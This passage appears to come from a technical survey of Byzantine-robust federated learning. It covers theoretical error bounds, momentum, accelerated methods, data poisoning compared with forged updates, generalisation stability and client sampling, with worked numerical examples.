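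The floor is of the order of √κ · G. For strongly convex losses, each honest client must compute a number of gradients at least of the order of

κσ²/ε² + σ²/((n − f̂)ε²) + √(L/μ) · log(μR/ε)

where R is the initial distance from the best model.

As in Alistarh and colleagues' bound, adding clients while the Byzantine share stays the same reduces the ordinary noise term, σ²/((n − f̂)ε²), but not the term added for robustness, κσ²/ε². With 100 clients and f̂ = 10, κ is at least 0.125, while 1/(n − f̂) is 0.011. Ignoring constants, tolerating ten attackers multiplies the noise-related work by about 12. With 1,000 clients and the same share of attackers, the factor is about 113.

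These limits apply to the number of gradients computed, not the number of rounds. A client can compute 1,000 gradients over 1,000 rounds or in batches of 100 over ten rounds, so larger batches can reduce the number of rounds that the first two terms require. No batch size reduces the last term, which remains even when gradients contain no noise. It is the classical minimum for a single machine without attackers. For non-convex losses, the corresponding term is L · (initial loss − minimum loss)/ε², and the two noise terms grow as 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε².

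The first term comes from a problem in which every client is honest and has the same loss. The true gradient at the starting point is 2ε, and the rule returns 0 whenever the bound set by κ allows it. With many clients, this happens when the squared gradient, 4ε², is smaller than κ times the variance of the clients' messages. That variance is σ²/m if each client averages m gradients, so the model cannot move until m exceeds about κσ²/(4ε²). For κ = 0.125, σ² = 9 and ε = 0.1, this threshold is about 28 gradients per client.

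Shi and colleagues say they consider the worst rule with a given κ, which no sensible server would use. Alistarh and colleagues considered the best rule that ignores clients' identities, and also assumed noise with a fixed limit. In their setting, the first term contains (f/n)² instead of κ. With ten attackers among 100 clients, (f/n)² is 0.01 and κ is 0.125. The larger figure therefore limits what anyone can prove from κ alone, and a well-designed rule may need far less computation.

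### Accelerated methods

Shi and colleagues then built methods to approach their limits. The basic one, Byrd-Nester, adds Nesterov's acceleration, a classical technique for speeding up gradient descent, to robust aggregation:

1. The server sends out a point slightly ahead of the current model, extrapolated in the direction of the last step.
2. Each honest client computes its gradient at that point on a batch large enough to suppress the noise.
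3. The server combines the gradients with a robust rule and takes a step from its accumulated result.

Without noise, the number of rounds needed is proportional to L/μ for ordinary gradient descent and √(L/μ) for the accelerated method. If L/μ is 100, the accelerated method needs roughly a tenth as many rounds. A second method, Byrd-reNester, restarts Byrd-Nester several times and doubles the batch size at each restart, which removes a logarithmic factor from the total computation. For non-convex losses, a third method solves a series of strongly convex problems with Byrd-reNester.

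Shi and colleagues describe these methods as optimal, which is accurate for non-convex losses up to constants and a logarithm. For strongly convex losses, the methods match the limits only in how the work depends on ε. Their proved error floor is higher than the lower bound by a factor of √(L/μ), and their noise terms are higher by a factor of (L/μ)^(3/2). When L/μ = 100, these factors are 10 and 1,000.

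Acceleration may also reduce accuracy somewhat. With noise-free gradients and B² = 0, the proved upper bound on the final excess loss is 48κG²/μ for Byrd-Nester and κG²/(2μ) for Allouah and colleagues' unaccelerated method. The bounds differ by a factor of 96, but the actual losses could differ by much less or not at all.

The experiments used MNIST images sorted by digit, nine attacks and fourteen aggregation rules. For a simple classifier with two Byzantine clients out of ten, Shi and colleagues recorded each method's highest accuracy during training under each attack and compared the methods by the lowest of these nine figures. Byrd-Nester did better than robust training with or without momentum for most of the rules. For a small convolutional network with five Byzantine clients out of 30, Byrd-Nester was best in most of the cases they plotted, and worker momentum was competitive.

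All three methods used a learning rate of 0.1, which may not have suited them equally well. The comparison excluded Byrd-reNester and the non-convex method, which have the strongest guarantees, because they require complicated tuning.

### Error floors with and without momentum

In April 2026, *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* combined both sources of disagreement, gradient noise and heterogeneity with a non-zero B². For non-convex losses, and leaving out constants, its error floors for the average squared gradient are

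without momentum: κ(σ² + G²)/(1 − κB²)

with worker momentum: κG²/(1 − κB²)

With or without momentum, the part of the error that shrinks falls in proportion to 1/√T. Momentum therefore lowers the final error but doesn't improve how fast training approaches it. With κ = 0.125, B² = 0 and the introduction's values of σ² = 9 and G² = 8.7, momentum would roughly halve the final error, from 2.2 to 1.1. If the loss satisfies a condition slightly weaker than strong convexity, the shrinking part falls in proportion to 1/T in either case.

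The paper proves matching lower bounds with only two clients, both of them honest. The aggregation rule causes all the error. It computes the mean and the standard deviation of the two updates and returns

mean − √κ · standard deviation

Its squared error is exactly κ times the variance, so it satisfies the definition of κ for honest clients.

Suppose the two clients have averages of 4 and 6 and report their gradients without noise, as w − 4 and w − 6. These gradients have a mean of w − 5 and a standard deviation of 1. With κ = 0.25, the rule returns w − 5.5, so training ends at 5.5 instead of 5. The honest gradient there is 0.5, and its square equals κG². Momentum cannot change this result, because the clients disagree by the same amount in every round.

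Noise can have the same effect even when the clients' data are identical. Let both clients hold the data points 1 and 7, so the best model is w = 4, and let each draw one point per round. In half the rounds they draw the same point, and the rule returns their common gradient. In the other half, one reports w − 1 and the other w − 7. The standard deviation of these gradients is 3, so the rule returns w − 5.5. The server's average step is therefore proportional to w − 4.75, and with a small learning rate training settles near 4.75.

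The noise averages out to zero, but the rule pushes in the same direction each time the two clients' messages differ. Worker momentum brings the messages closer together, which makes this push smaller.

The lower bound proves that theorists can improve the upper bound only by a constant factor unless they use some property of the rule other than κ. It does not apply to every rule with a given κ, because when every client is honest, plain averaging satisfies the same condition for any κ and has no error floor. Allouah and colleagues' bound is smaller for most rules, but it holds for every algorithm.

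The bounds match less closely for training with momentum. The detailed theorem requires κB² to be below 1/56. If B² is 1, even the best possible rule meets this requirement only when fewer than one client in 58 is Byzantine, although the breakdown point is one in three. Throughout the range that the theorem covers, the factor 1 − κB², which expresses the effect of B², is above 0.98 and so hardly changes the result.

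The proof's constants are also large. With B² = 0, the guaranteed floor is 56κG² with momentum, compared with about κ(σ² + G²) without it when the learning rate is small. With these constants, momentum improves the guarantee only if the noise variance σ² exceeds about 55G². The paper notes that other choices in the proof would change the constants, and momentum helped in practice without that much noise.

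### Separating noise from heterogeneity in experiments

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* reports its experimental results as curves, without listing final values. The first experiment used 20 honest clients with one-dimensional losses and the worst rule that κ allows. As the formula predicts, the final error grew with B² and κ, and training worked over a narrower range of B² when κ was larger.

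The next experiments trained a small neural network on MNIST with 17 clients, using Krum or Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean and both kinds of median. The baseline averaged over the honest clients only, with momentum. Batches of 1 or 64 images set the noise level, and a parameter α set how much the clients' data differed (0.1 for very different, 10 for similar). With no attacker, the results were as follows.

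| Clients' data | Batch size | Robust rules without momentum | Robust rules with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very different | 64 | noticeably worse than averaging | about the same as without momentum |
| Similar | 1 | much worse than averaging | close to averaging |
| Very different | 1 | worse than with momentum | better, but still worse than averaging |

These results fit the theory well. Momentum removed most of the loss when noise caused it and almost none when heterogeneity did. This pattern held when four Byzantine clients flipped labels, reversed their updates or used the attack from *A Little Is Enough*. It also held for a larger network on CIFAR10 after 50,000 rounds. Nobody measured κ, G² or B² for these networks, so the experiments support the predicted direction of each effect but can't confirm its predicted size.

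### Ways around the lower bounds

The bounds that apply to every algorithm assume that the server has no outside information, that honest clients disagree even at the best model, and that attackers can imitate honest clients. A method can do better than these bounds only when at least one of these assumptions fails.

In the ten-client example, a few trusted data points that represented the honest clients' data would show whether those clients' average was closer to 0 or to 3/7. Such points help only if they cover the unusual clients' data. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* explicitly excludes methods that rely on trusted data, such as Zeno, from its analysis. Repeated computation can also help, but only where clients are allowed to share data.

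The second assumption fails if one model is optimal for every honest client. Their gradients then all vanish at the same point, so G² can be zero, which removes the floor. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that robust training can reach the exact optimum in this case. They expect the result to apply to overparameterised models, which have enough parameters to fit every client's training data. The attackers' share must still stay below a limit that depends on B², because the error in the three-client regression example is unlimited even though G² = 0. Reweighting clients' examples, as in WoLA, lowers the floor by reducing G².

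The third assumption describes the worst case, and actual attackers may be fewer or less skilful. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.1% a realistic share of Byzantine clients for data poisoning. At that share, if B² is small, the minimum excess loss is only about 0.000125 · G²/μ. A server comes close to this minimum only if its rule's κ shrinks as the number of attackers falls, which is not the case for Krum or the medians used alone.

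An attacker can imitate honest clients without forging an update. In the ten-client example, the Byzantine clients follow the training procedure correctly on data with the wrong average, so data poisoning alone could cause the same error.

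## Poisoned data compared with forged updates, 2022–2026

Poisoning data is easier than forging updates because the attacker does not have to take over a client's training software. If real attackers can only corrupt data, a server that defends against arbitrary updates may be discarding information from honest clients to stop attacks that nobody can carry out. Researchers have examined this possibility by testing attacks under conditions closer to real deployments and by comparing the best guarantees that any method can give against each threat.

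### Attacks on large deployments

Shejwalkar and colleagues base their low estimates of the share of Byzantine clients, 0.01% for forged updates and 0.1% for data poisoning, partly on cost. To forge updates, an attacker must buy phones at about $25 each and remove their security restrictions, rent a large undetected botnet, or compromise a popular app. The attacker also needs engineers to keep the malicious code working as the target app changes. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that these engineers could use the same access for bank fraud or ransomware instead. An insider who could reach 10% or more of the clients would probably control the server too, and no aggregation rule helps against a dishonest server.

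This argument is stronger for large federations than for small ones. At $25 per phone, an attacker would need $2.5 million to control 0.01% of Gboard's billion installations, but only $2,500 to control 1% of a federation of 10,000 phones.

Shejwalkar and colleagues designed stronger attacks of both kinds for their tests. To forge an update, the attacker trains its copy of the model to increase the loss, then scales the resulting update to do as much damage as the server's rule allows. To poison data, the attacker flips labels and chooses how many mislabelled examples to use. Using more makes the update larger and more harmful, but also easier to detect. In one version, the attacker gives each example the label to which its own model assigns the lowest probability.

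Norm bounding, one of the simplest defences, stopped these attacks when the share of attackers was realistic. The server scales any update longer than a threshold down to that length, then averages all the updates. In the six-client example with the forged update (−45, −45), a threshold of 5 reduces the squared error from 128 to 4.0. In a large federation, the server rarely selects an attacker, and the threshold limits the damage when it does. When up to 1% of clients were Byzantine, norm bounding, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean each lost less than one percentage point of accuracy in most settings.

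In a longer test, 0.1% of clients forged updates for 5,000 rounds. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean lost no accuracy, while norm bounding lost less than five points. On FEMNIST with 10% of clients Byzantine, the trimmed mean, despite its stronger theoretical guarantee, did worse than norm bounding. Without an attack, norm bounding also matched the accuracy of averaging on CIFAR10, and it takes about as little computation as averaging.

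Limiting how many examples each client may use also helps against data poisoning. In the main tests, each poisoned client had 20,000 or 50,000 mislabelled examples, while an honest client had about 20 examples on FEMNIST and 50 on CIFAR10. When Shejwalkar and colleagues cut the poisoned client's total to 100 times the honest average, which they consider a realistic maximum, poisoning up to 1% of clients had a negligible effect on both datasets, even with plain averaging. The app can enforce the limit because an attacker who only poisons data does not control the app.

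In "Back to the Drawing Board" (2022), Shejwalkar et al. consider forged updates unrealistic for federations of up to about 100 organisations, such as banks or hospitals. An attacker would have to break into a professionally maintained system and stay there, or persuade an organisation to breach its contract. They tested data poisoning with 50 organisations, each of which collected data from many users. Users with poisoned data had no effect on the model even with plain averaging, whether they were spread evenly or concentrated in a few organisations.

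The results for plain averaging under forged updates are less convincing because the paper reports them inconsistently. When 0.01% of clients forge updates on FEMNIST, the loss is 10 percentage points in the introduction but about 2 in the results section. When 0.1% of clients have poisoned data, the loss is 2 points in the introduction and about 5 in the results section.

Shejwalkar and colleagues also recorded the highest accuracy the model reached in any round. They note that learning with averaging stops as soon as the server selects one client that forges a huge update. With 0.01% of clients Byzantine and 50 clients per round, this would happen at least once in about nine out of ten runs of 500 rounds. The recorded accuracy may therefore come from a model that the attacker later destroyed. To recover that accuracy, an operator would have to notice the damage and restore an earlier copy.

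Other researchers objected to the small shares of attackers. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, call the study by Shejwalkar and colleagues restrictive because it considers only cases where less than 0.1% of clients are poisoned and offers no theory. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, note that Facebook removed about six billion fake accounts in 2019. They expect activists, companies and politicians to feed false data to systems that learn from users. Shejwalkar and colleagues had also mentioned Facebook's fake accounts, but argued that a provider with millions of them should fix its security checks before it deploys federated learning.

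### When poisoned data can imitate forged gradients

Farhadkhani and colleagues also questioned whether data poisoning is the weaker threat. They studied personalised federated learning, in which each client trains its own model and the server maintains a shared one. Each client minimises its own loss plus a penalty proportional to the squared distance between its personal model and the shared one. The shared model then settles at the average of the personal models.

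Suppose two honest clients have averages of 2 and 4, and an attacker wants the shared model to settle at 10. The attacker needs a personal model of 24, because (2 + 4 + 24)/3 = 10. It can send forged gradients that pull the shared model towards 24, or fill its dataset with the value 24 and follow the training procedure correctly. If all three clients hold the same large number of data points, the shared model ends at 10 in either case.

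The theorem generalises this example. An attacker can steer the shared model to a target with converging forged gradients if and only if it can bring the model arbitrarily close to that target with poisoned data. In the proof, the limit of the forged gradients corresponds to some personal model, and the attacker constructs a dataset that produces this model.

The theorem applies to convex losses and a single attacker. It assumes that any client with enough data can make its personal model match the model that generated the data. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that this assumption holds for standard forms of linear regression and classification. The assumption fails when valid data must lie between 0 and 10, as in the introduction's example, because no such dataset has an average of 24.

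The equivalence also does not cover attacks that keep changing throughout training, or servers that combine gradients with a robust rule. However, Farhadkhani and colleagues found a simple protection within their own system, which is to penalise the distance between the personal and shared models instead of the squared distance. This limits each client's influence on the shared model, as in the geometric median. In the example, the shared model would settle near 4, the median of 2, 4 and 24.

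### The error and delay that poisoned data can cause

Two years later, a group with some of the same members compared the two threats for a single shared model and a robust server. In *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) concluded that defending against arbitrary updates is not overkill even if attackers can only corrupt data, because data poisoning alone forces an error of the same order.

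Their analysis uses a condition slightly weaker than strong convexity and sets B² to zero. Data poisoning by f clients forces the same minimum excess loss that Karimireddy and colleagues had proved for Byzantine clients, of the order of (f/n) · G²/μ, and the proof uses the same argument. To come within ε of this floor, a method needs a number of rounds at least of the order of

(1 + f)/n · σ²/(με) + (L/μ) · log(Q₀/ε)

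where Q₀ is the excess loss at the start. The second term remains when there is no gradient noise, and attackers do not affect it. The first is the time needed to average out the noise.

As in Karimireddy and colleagues' guarantee for worker momentum, the length of the noise-limited part of training is proportional to (1 + f)/n, where f of the n clients are poisoned. With 100 clients, one poisoned client doubles this factor from 0.01 to 0.02, and ten raise it to 0.11, so this part of training takes 11 times as long as with none. With 1,000 clients, of whom 100 are poisoned, the factor is 0.101, so this part takes only about 8% fewer rounds than with ten poisoned among 100.

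The new lower bound proves that, apart from constants, no method can avoid this delay. An example with 100 clients that each draw one data point per round for 1,000 rounds shows why:

- **Honest federation.** For every client, one data point in 20,000 is 100 and the rest are 0, so the true average is 0.005.
- **Poisoned federation.** The 90 honest clients hold only zeros, so the true average is 0. In the ten poisoned datasets, one data point in 2,000 is 100.

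In both cases, the server receives about five reports based on the value 100 during all of training, mostly from different clients, which is too little evidence to tell the two cases apart. Records of who sent what exposed the attackers who targeted memoryless rules because each had to send many unusual reports, but here a poisoned client typically sends one or none.

Longer training gives the server more evidence. To stay hidden for 4,000 rounds with the same noise variance, the attackers would have to imitate a federation in which one data point in 80,000 has the value 200. The true average would then be 0.0025, half as large as before, and the excess loss would be a quarter as large. This part of the error shrinks in proportion to 1/T, so it approaches zero as the number of rounds T grows.

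The bounds by Alistarh and colleagues contain (f/n)² instead of f/n. Their lower bound uses normally distributed data, and their upper bound assumes a fixed limit on gradient noise. Neither setting allows for rare but very large values like these.

### A robust method that matches the lower bound

Farhadkhani and colleagues then proved that a known robust method, worker momentum combined with the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, attains the floor even against forged updates. The learning rate stays constant for the first half of training and then falls, while the momentum coefficient rises. With noise-free gradients, the error approaches the floor exponentially fast, much faster than the best earlier guarantee for such losses.

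An operator who needs protection against the worst possible poisoned data can therefore also defend against forged updates without worsening the order of the training error, but the constants are much less favourable. With 100 clients and f = 10, the method's guaranteed floor is about 3.8 · G²/μ, while Allouah and colleagues' lower bound is 0.016 · G²/μ. In the proved noise term, going from no attackers to ten multiplies the number of rounds by about 85 instead of 11.

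The upper bound on the number of noise-limited rounds also contains the ratio L/μ, which is missing from the lower bound, so the gap between the bounds widens by another factor of L/μ. Farhadkhani and colleagues conjecture that the ratio is unavoidable for the losses they study, because the best known result without attackers contains it too.

They also considered bad examples spread across all clients. Suppose f clients have fully corrupted datasets and each of the others has s examples, of which b are corrupt. The smallest error that any method can guarantee is of the order of

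(f/n) · G²/μ + (b/s) · σ²/μ

One method reaches this order by filtering both the gradients of individual examples on each client and the clients' updates on the server. The second term does not shrink with more rounds because each client keeps using the same examples.

According to this formula, corrupting every example on 10% of clients causes an error proportional to G², while corrupting 10% of the examples on every client causes an error proportional to σ². Farhadkhani and colleagues conclude that corrupting whole clients is more harmful in practice, because clients' data usually differ greatly. That follows only if the differences between clients exceed those between examples on the same client. With the introduction's values of G² = 8.7 and σ² = 9, the two kinds of corruption are about equally harmful.

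### Averaging under label poisoning

Peng and colleagues studied attackers who can only change labels. In their example, a large organisation trains a spam filter on its users' email, and a hostile user can mark spam as legitimate but cannot alter the software. Their main assumption is that each poisoned client's gradient lies within a distance A of the average honest gradient at every value of the model's parameters.

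Forged updates do not satisfy this assumption, but wrong labels often do. Softmax regression, a simple classifier, assigns a probability to each label, so a wrong label can cause only a limited error. Peng and colleagues proved that, whatever an example's label, its gradient is at most twice as long as the vector of its features, such as pixel values. The assumption would fail for ordinary linear regression, where a patient's blood pressure recorded as 1,000,000 would produce an enormous gradient.

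They measure heterogeneity by the largest distance between any honest client's gradient and the honest average, written here as G_max. For non-convex losses and clients that use momentum, they proved three results about the error floor, measured as the average squared gradient:

- **Robust rules (Theorem 7).** If a rule's error is at most ρ times the largest distance of an honest update from the honest mean, the floor is at most of the order of ρ² · G_max².
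- **Averaging (Theorem 8).** The floor is at most of the order of (f/n)² · A².
- **Any method that cannot identify the poisoned clients (Theorem 9).** In the worst case, the floor is at least of the order of (f/n)² · min(A², G_max²).

The averaging result follows from a limit on how far poisoned clients can move the average. With f poisoned clients out of n, the plain average differs from the honest clients' average by f/n times the distance between the poisoned and honest averages. That distance is at most A, so if one client in ten is poisoned and A = 5, the result shifts by at most 0.5.

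When clients hold very different data, A and G_max are similar in size. A client that holds only pictures of the digit 3 already sends an unusual gradient, and wrong labels make it only slightly more unusual. In this case, averaging reaches the lower bound for any share of poisoned clients. The table gives the order of each floor in units of G_max² when A equals G_max. FABA is a 2019 rule that repeatedly removes the update farthest from the mean.

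| Rule | Order of the floor | 10% poisoned | 30% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | (f/n)² | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Trimmed mean | (f/n)²/(1 − 2f/n)² | 0.016 | 0.56 |
| FABA | (f/n)²/(1 − 3f/n)² | 0.020 | 9 |
| Centered clipping | f/n | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Lower bound | (f/n)² | 0.01 | 0.09 |

These values leave out constants and compare upper bounds, so they do not prove that averaging always has the smallest actual error. Peng and colleagues' summary of the rates also omits a factor that appears in their proof for the trimmed mean and can be as large as the number of honest clients.

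### Why both results can hold

Farhadkhani and colleagues proved in 2024 that a robust rule has the best possible order of error under data poisoning, and Peng and colleagues proved the same for averaging. Their lower bounds, (f/n) · G² and (f/n)² · G_max² respectively, are nearly equal for the hardest problems. In those problems only a few honest clients are unusual, so the average G² is much smaller than the maximum G_max². With 80 honest clients reporting 0, ten honest clients reporting 1 and ten attackers, the two expressions equal about 0.0099 and 0.0079.

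The robust method's upper bound holds however extreme the poisoned data are, while the upper bound for averaging grows with A. If honest clients all hold similar data, A can be much larger than G_max, and averaging loses its advantage.

The ten-client example shows how averaging can do better than the median. Three clients report 1 and seven report 0, so the best model is either 0 or 3/7, depending on which three clients are lying. Averaging returns 0.3, which is off by at most 0.3. The median returns 0, which is off by 0.43 if the three unusual clients are honest. Averaging gives an unusual client partial weight, which is a sensible compromise if that client may be honest and cannot do much harm if it is not.

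### Experiments with one poisoned client in ten

Peng and colleagues compared averaging with the trimmed mean, FABA, centered clipping and LFighter, a defence against label poisoning that clusters the clients' gradients and discards the group that looks poisoned. They trained a softmax classifier and a small neural network on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR10. One of the ten clients poisoned its labels, replacing each label y either with 9 − y or, following Shejwalkar and colleagues, with the label to which the current shared model gave the lowest probability. The table summarises their accuracy curves.

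| Clients' data | Softmax classifier, MNIST | Neural networks, MNIST and CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| Same distribution | averaging clearly the worst | nearly all rules close to training without an attack |
| Moderately different | FABA and LFighter best | little difference on MNIST; averaging, FABA and LFighter best on CIFAR10 |
| One class per client | averaging best, but all well below training without an attack | averaging best; trimmed mean failed |

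Peng and colleagues also measured the smallest values of A and G_max that fitted each training run. A stayed bounded throughout. G_max grew as the clients' data differed more and came close to A when each client held data from only one class, as the theory requires.

A further test on MNIST varied both the heterogeneity and the share of labels that the poisoned client flipped. At the highest level of heterogeneity, averaging was best whether the client flipped all its labels or none. Flipping none meant there was no attack, so part of averaging's advantage comes from using honest information that robust rules discard.

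In the test with one class per client, there were ten classes and ten clients, so the poisoned client held every training image of its class. The model could not have learned that class correctly under any aggregation rule, which helps to explain why every method fell short of training without an attack. Removing the poisoned client would have helped little, and removing an honest client by mistake would have eliminated all the training images of another class.

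Peng and colleagues recommend averaging when clients' data differ enough, or when poisoned labels disturb gradients about as much as differences between honest clients do. An operator who follows this advice has to be confident that nobody can forge an update, because a single forged one can move the average anywhere.

### Performance on unseen data

The guarantees so far concern how well a method minimises the training loss, but not the generalisation error, which is the difference between a model's loss on new data and its loss on training data. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) proved that forged updates can increase this error more than any poisoned data can.

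They used algorithmic stability, which measures how much a trained model depends on any single example. A training method is ε-uniformly stable if replacing any one example on an honest client changes the model's expected loss on any data point by at most ε. Its generalisation error is then also at most ε.

For convex losses whose gradients have length at most C, they proved these upper bounds on ε after T rounds:

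forged updates: 2ηC²T · (√κ + 1/((n − f)s))

poisoned data: 2ηC²T · (f/(n − f) + 1/((n − f)s))

Here η is the learning rate, s is the number of examples per client, and κ is a version of the robustness coefficient based on the variance in the direction where honest updates vary most. The last term in each bound is the ordinary effect of one example, and the other term comes from the attackers. Only the last term shrinks as clients collect more data.

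The bound for forged updates covers any robust rule, while the bound for poisoned data covers rules that average n − f gradients, such as SMEA, which picks the n − f updates that vary least in their most variable direction. Boudou and colleagues proved that the order of the poisoned-data bound cannot be improved for SMEA. They also proved that when at least a third of the clients forge updates, the instability of SMEA is at least of the order of ηC²T · √(f/(n − 2f)). The table compares the attackers' contributions for 15 clients.

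| Byzantine clients | Forged updates, √(f/(n − 2f)) | Poisoned data, f/(n − f) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 1.41 | 0.67 | 2.1 |
| 7 | 2.65 | 0.88 | 3.0 |

The ratio grows with the number of clients when attackers are close to a majority. With 100 clients, 49 of them Byzantine, it is about 5.2.

### How one example can change the model

The proof for forged updates uses attackers who watch the other clients and react. Suppose there are ten honest clients with one example each. Five always report a gradient of 1 and five always report −1, so the honest average is 0. Five Byzantine clients report 2. SMEA selects the five 2s and the five 1s because their variance is 0.25, compared with 1 for the honest clients. The server averages the selected gradients to get 1.5, and with η = 1 the model moves from 0 to −7.5 after five rounds.

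If replacing one honest example makes its client report 0 instead of 1, the attackers notice the change and send huge values, which SMEA rejects. The server then averages the ten honest reports to get −0.1, and the model ends at 0.5, which is 8 away from where it ended with the original example.

Clients with poisoned data cannot react in this way because they have to choose their data before training starts. Their gradients are also subject to the same limit C as other clients' gradients. However, they can still make the server's choice of clients depend on a single example. Suppose three clients report gradients of 0, −1 and 0.99, and SMEA averages the closest two. It selects 0 and 0.99, which average 0.495. If the first client has ten examples and the gradient of one changes from 0 to −1, the client's gradient becomes −0.1. SMEA then selects −0.1 and −1, which average −0.55.

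Plain averaging does not have this instability under data poisoning, because it never switches between groups of clients. SMEA's sensitivity is therefore a further drawback of robustness when attackers can only corrupt data. This sensitivity can appear without an attacker, because three honest clients could report the same gradients. Boudou and colleagues know of no robust rule that avoids the problem and leave open whether one exists.

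### Measuring the generalisation gap

To turn the difference in stability into a difference in generalisation error, Boudou and colleagues constructed a problem in which the two quantities are exactly proportional. For SMEA, when at least a third of the clients are Byzantine, some forging attack causes a generalisation error that exceeds the error under every data-poisoning attack by at least the order of the ratio in the table.

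They tested this on the constructed problem, with 15 clients, one example per client, one to seven attackers and five passes through the data. Under the worst-case data poisoning, the measured generalisation error closely matched the theory, which gives 0.026 with one poisoned client, 0.15 with five and 0.31 with seven. The errors under the forging attack, plotted as curves, were significantly larger for every number of attackers.

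For fewer than five attackers, this result is only experimental. No one has proved whether the gap for smaller shares is a constant factor or grows with the size of the federation. The test problem has a single parameter and a linear loss, chosen to make the gap visible, so the result cannot be used to predict how much a neural network would lose. Forged updates also did more damage than flipped labels in most of Fang and colleagues' tests on real data.

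The gap is consistent with the 2022 equivalence and the 2024 optimality result. Boudou and colleagues point out that the equivalence concerned ordinary averaging, which protects against neither threat. In the 2024 analysis, honest clients draw fresh examples in every round, so the model never trains repeatedly on one fixed sample. In most real federations, clients reuse their data.

Boudou and colleagues suggest using zero-knowledge proofs to reduce the stronger threat, forged updates, to the weaker one, poisoned data. Each client would prove cryptographically, without revealing its data, that the data lie in a valid range and that it computed its update correctly from data it had committed to in advance. A client could then no longer forge updates, but it could still commit to poisoned data, so the server would still need an aggregation method that withstands poisoning. Peng and colleagues'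 results suggest that plain averaging could be that method for a classifier trained on data that differ greatly between clients.

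## Client sampling, local training and privacy noise, 2022–2026

Most of the guarantees discussed so far assume that every client takes part in every round and sends one complete gradient. In practice, the server samples a few clients at a time, the clients train for several steps and compress their updates, and the system may have to protect their privacy. Each of these features changes how much an attacker can interfere with training.

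### Byzantine majorities by chance

If 30 of 150 clients are Byzantine, the proportion is 20%, well within what many robust rules tolerate. But a server that samples only a few clients per round will sometimes draw more attackers than honest clients, and no rule that only compares updates can protect the model in that round.

| Clients sampled per round | Chance of a Byzantine majority in one round | Chance of at least one in 500 rounds |
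|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.88% | 98.8% |
| 31 | 0.0006% | 0.3% |

Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, worked out how many clients a server should sample. To keep attackers below half of the sample in all T rounds with probability P, it is enough to draw

2 + (2 · ln(4T/(1 − P))) / ln(n²/(4f(n − f)))

clients per round, rounded up. For 500 rounds and P = 99%, this gives 57 clients if 20% are Byzantine and 26 if 10% are. At 0.1%, the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for data poisoning, seven are enough. The formula depends on the share of attackers and not on the size of the federation, so the same samples would do for a million clients. It is also cautious, since the table shows that 31 clients already make a Byzantine majority very unlikely at 20%.

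Allouah and colleagues ran a test on FEMNIST with 30 attackers among 150 clients, and training failed when the server sampled fewer than about 30 clients per round. The set-up partly guaranteed this result, because it let the attackers reset every model parameter to zero in any round that contained more than f̂ of them.

Sampling also weakens the robustness guarantee, because f̂ has to cover the round with the most attackers, not just the average round. With 15 attackers among 150 clients and a sample of 26, an average round contains 2.6 attackers, but Allouah and colleagues set f̂ to 11. The smallest possible robustness coefficient κ is then 11/(26 − 22) = 2.75, compared with 0.125 if all 150 clients took part. An exact count of the possible draws shows that f̂ = 9 would cover all 500 rounds with a probability above 99%. The minimum κ would then be 1.125, still nine times as high as with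 full participation.

Larger samples reduce this effect up to a point. If a fifth of the clients are Byzantine, sampling 186 clients per round is enough to bring the error floor to the same order as with full participation, and sampling more helps little. Without Byzantine clients, larger samples keep speeding up training.

Sampling also weakens worker momentum, because a client that rarely takes part has no recent gradients to average. With 26 of 150 clients sampled per round, each takes part about once every six rounds, and in a federation of millions a client may take part only once. Allouah and colleagues therefore analysed training without momentum, and gradient noise again contributes to their error floor. They leave open whether another method could prevent this.

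### Clipping gradient differences

A server can also limit the harm when most of the clients it samples are Byzantine. Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once*, adapted the variance-reduction method Byz-VR-MARINA to do this. As in the original method, honest clients send gradient differences in most rounds and full gradients in the rest, which occur with a small probability p. The server samples only a few clients in the difference rounds and a larger group in the full-gradient rounds. Before it applies the robust rule to the differences, it shortens any that are longer than 2L times the distance the model has just moved, where L bounds how fast gradients change.

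An honest client's uncompressed difference is at most L times the distance the model moved, so the limit does not affect it. If L = 1 and the model has moved by 0.01, a round consisting entirely of attackers can shift the server's gradient estimate by about 0.02. The limit tightens as training converges and the model moves less each round. Malinovsky and colleagues proved convergence even when the server usually samples a single client.

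The main practical difficulty is the occasional larger rounds, which must include enough clients to keep the attackers within the rule's limit even if the server draws all of them. With 30 attackers and a rule that tolerates 40%, such a round needs 75 clients. If 1% of a million clients are Byzantine, the same rule requires 25,000.

The proof also requires a learning rate that can shrink in proportion to p, and the error floor is proportional to G²/p, as in the original method. Allouah and colleagues object that p must be about one over the number of examples per client to keep computation comparable to ordinary training. The floor could then be very high for clients with a lot of data.

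Malinovsky and colleagues designed the shift-back attack to test the method. Byzantine clients behave honestly until they form a majority of the clients sampled in a round, then try to push the model back to its starting point. Their earlier updates therefore don't reveal them as attackers. With five attackers among 20 clients and four clients sampled per round, the attackers form a majority in 3.2% of rounds.

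In a logistic regression test, training stayed at the starting point without clipping but converged to the exact solution with it. Every client held the full dataset, so there was no heterogeneity to cause an error floor. Malinovsky and colleagues also combined clipping with worker momentum, a combination their proof does not cover, to train a neural network on heterogeneous MNIST data. Without clipping, both median rules they tested failed under the shift-back attack. Clipping did no harm under the three other attacks.

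### Several local steps

Clients that train for several steps between rounds save communication, but each moves towards the best model for its own data. Suppose one client's gradient is w and another's is 9(w − 10). The best shared model is w = 9, where the two gradients are 9 and −9 and cancel. If both clients start there and train until they reach their own best models, 0 and 10, they report changes of −9 and 1. Averaging these moves the shared model to 5, even though both clients are honest. A robust rule must also accept honest updates this far apart.

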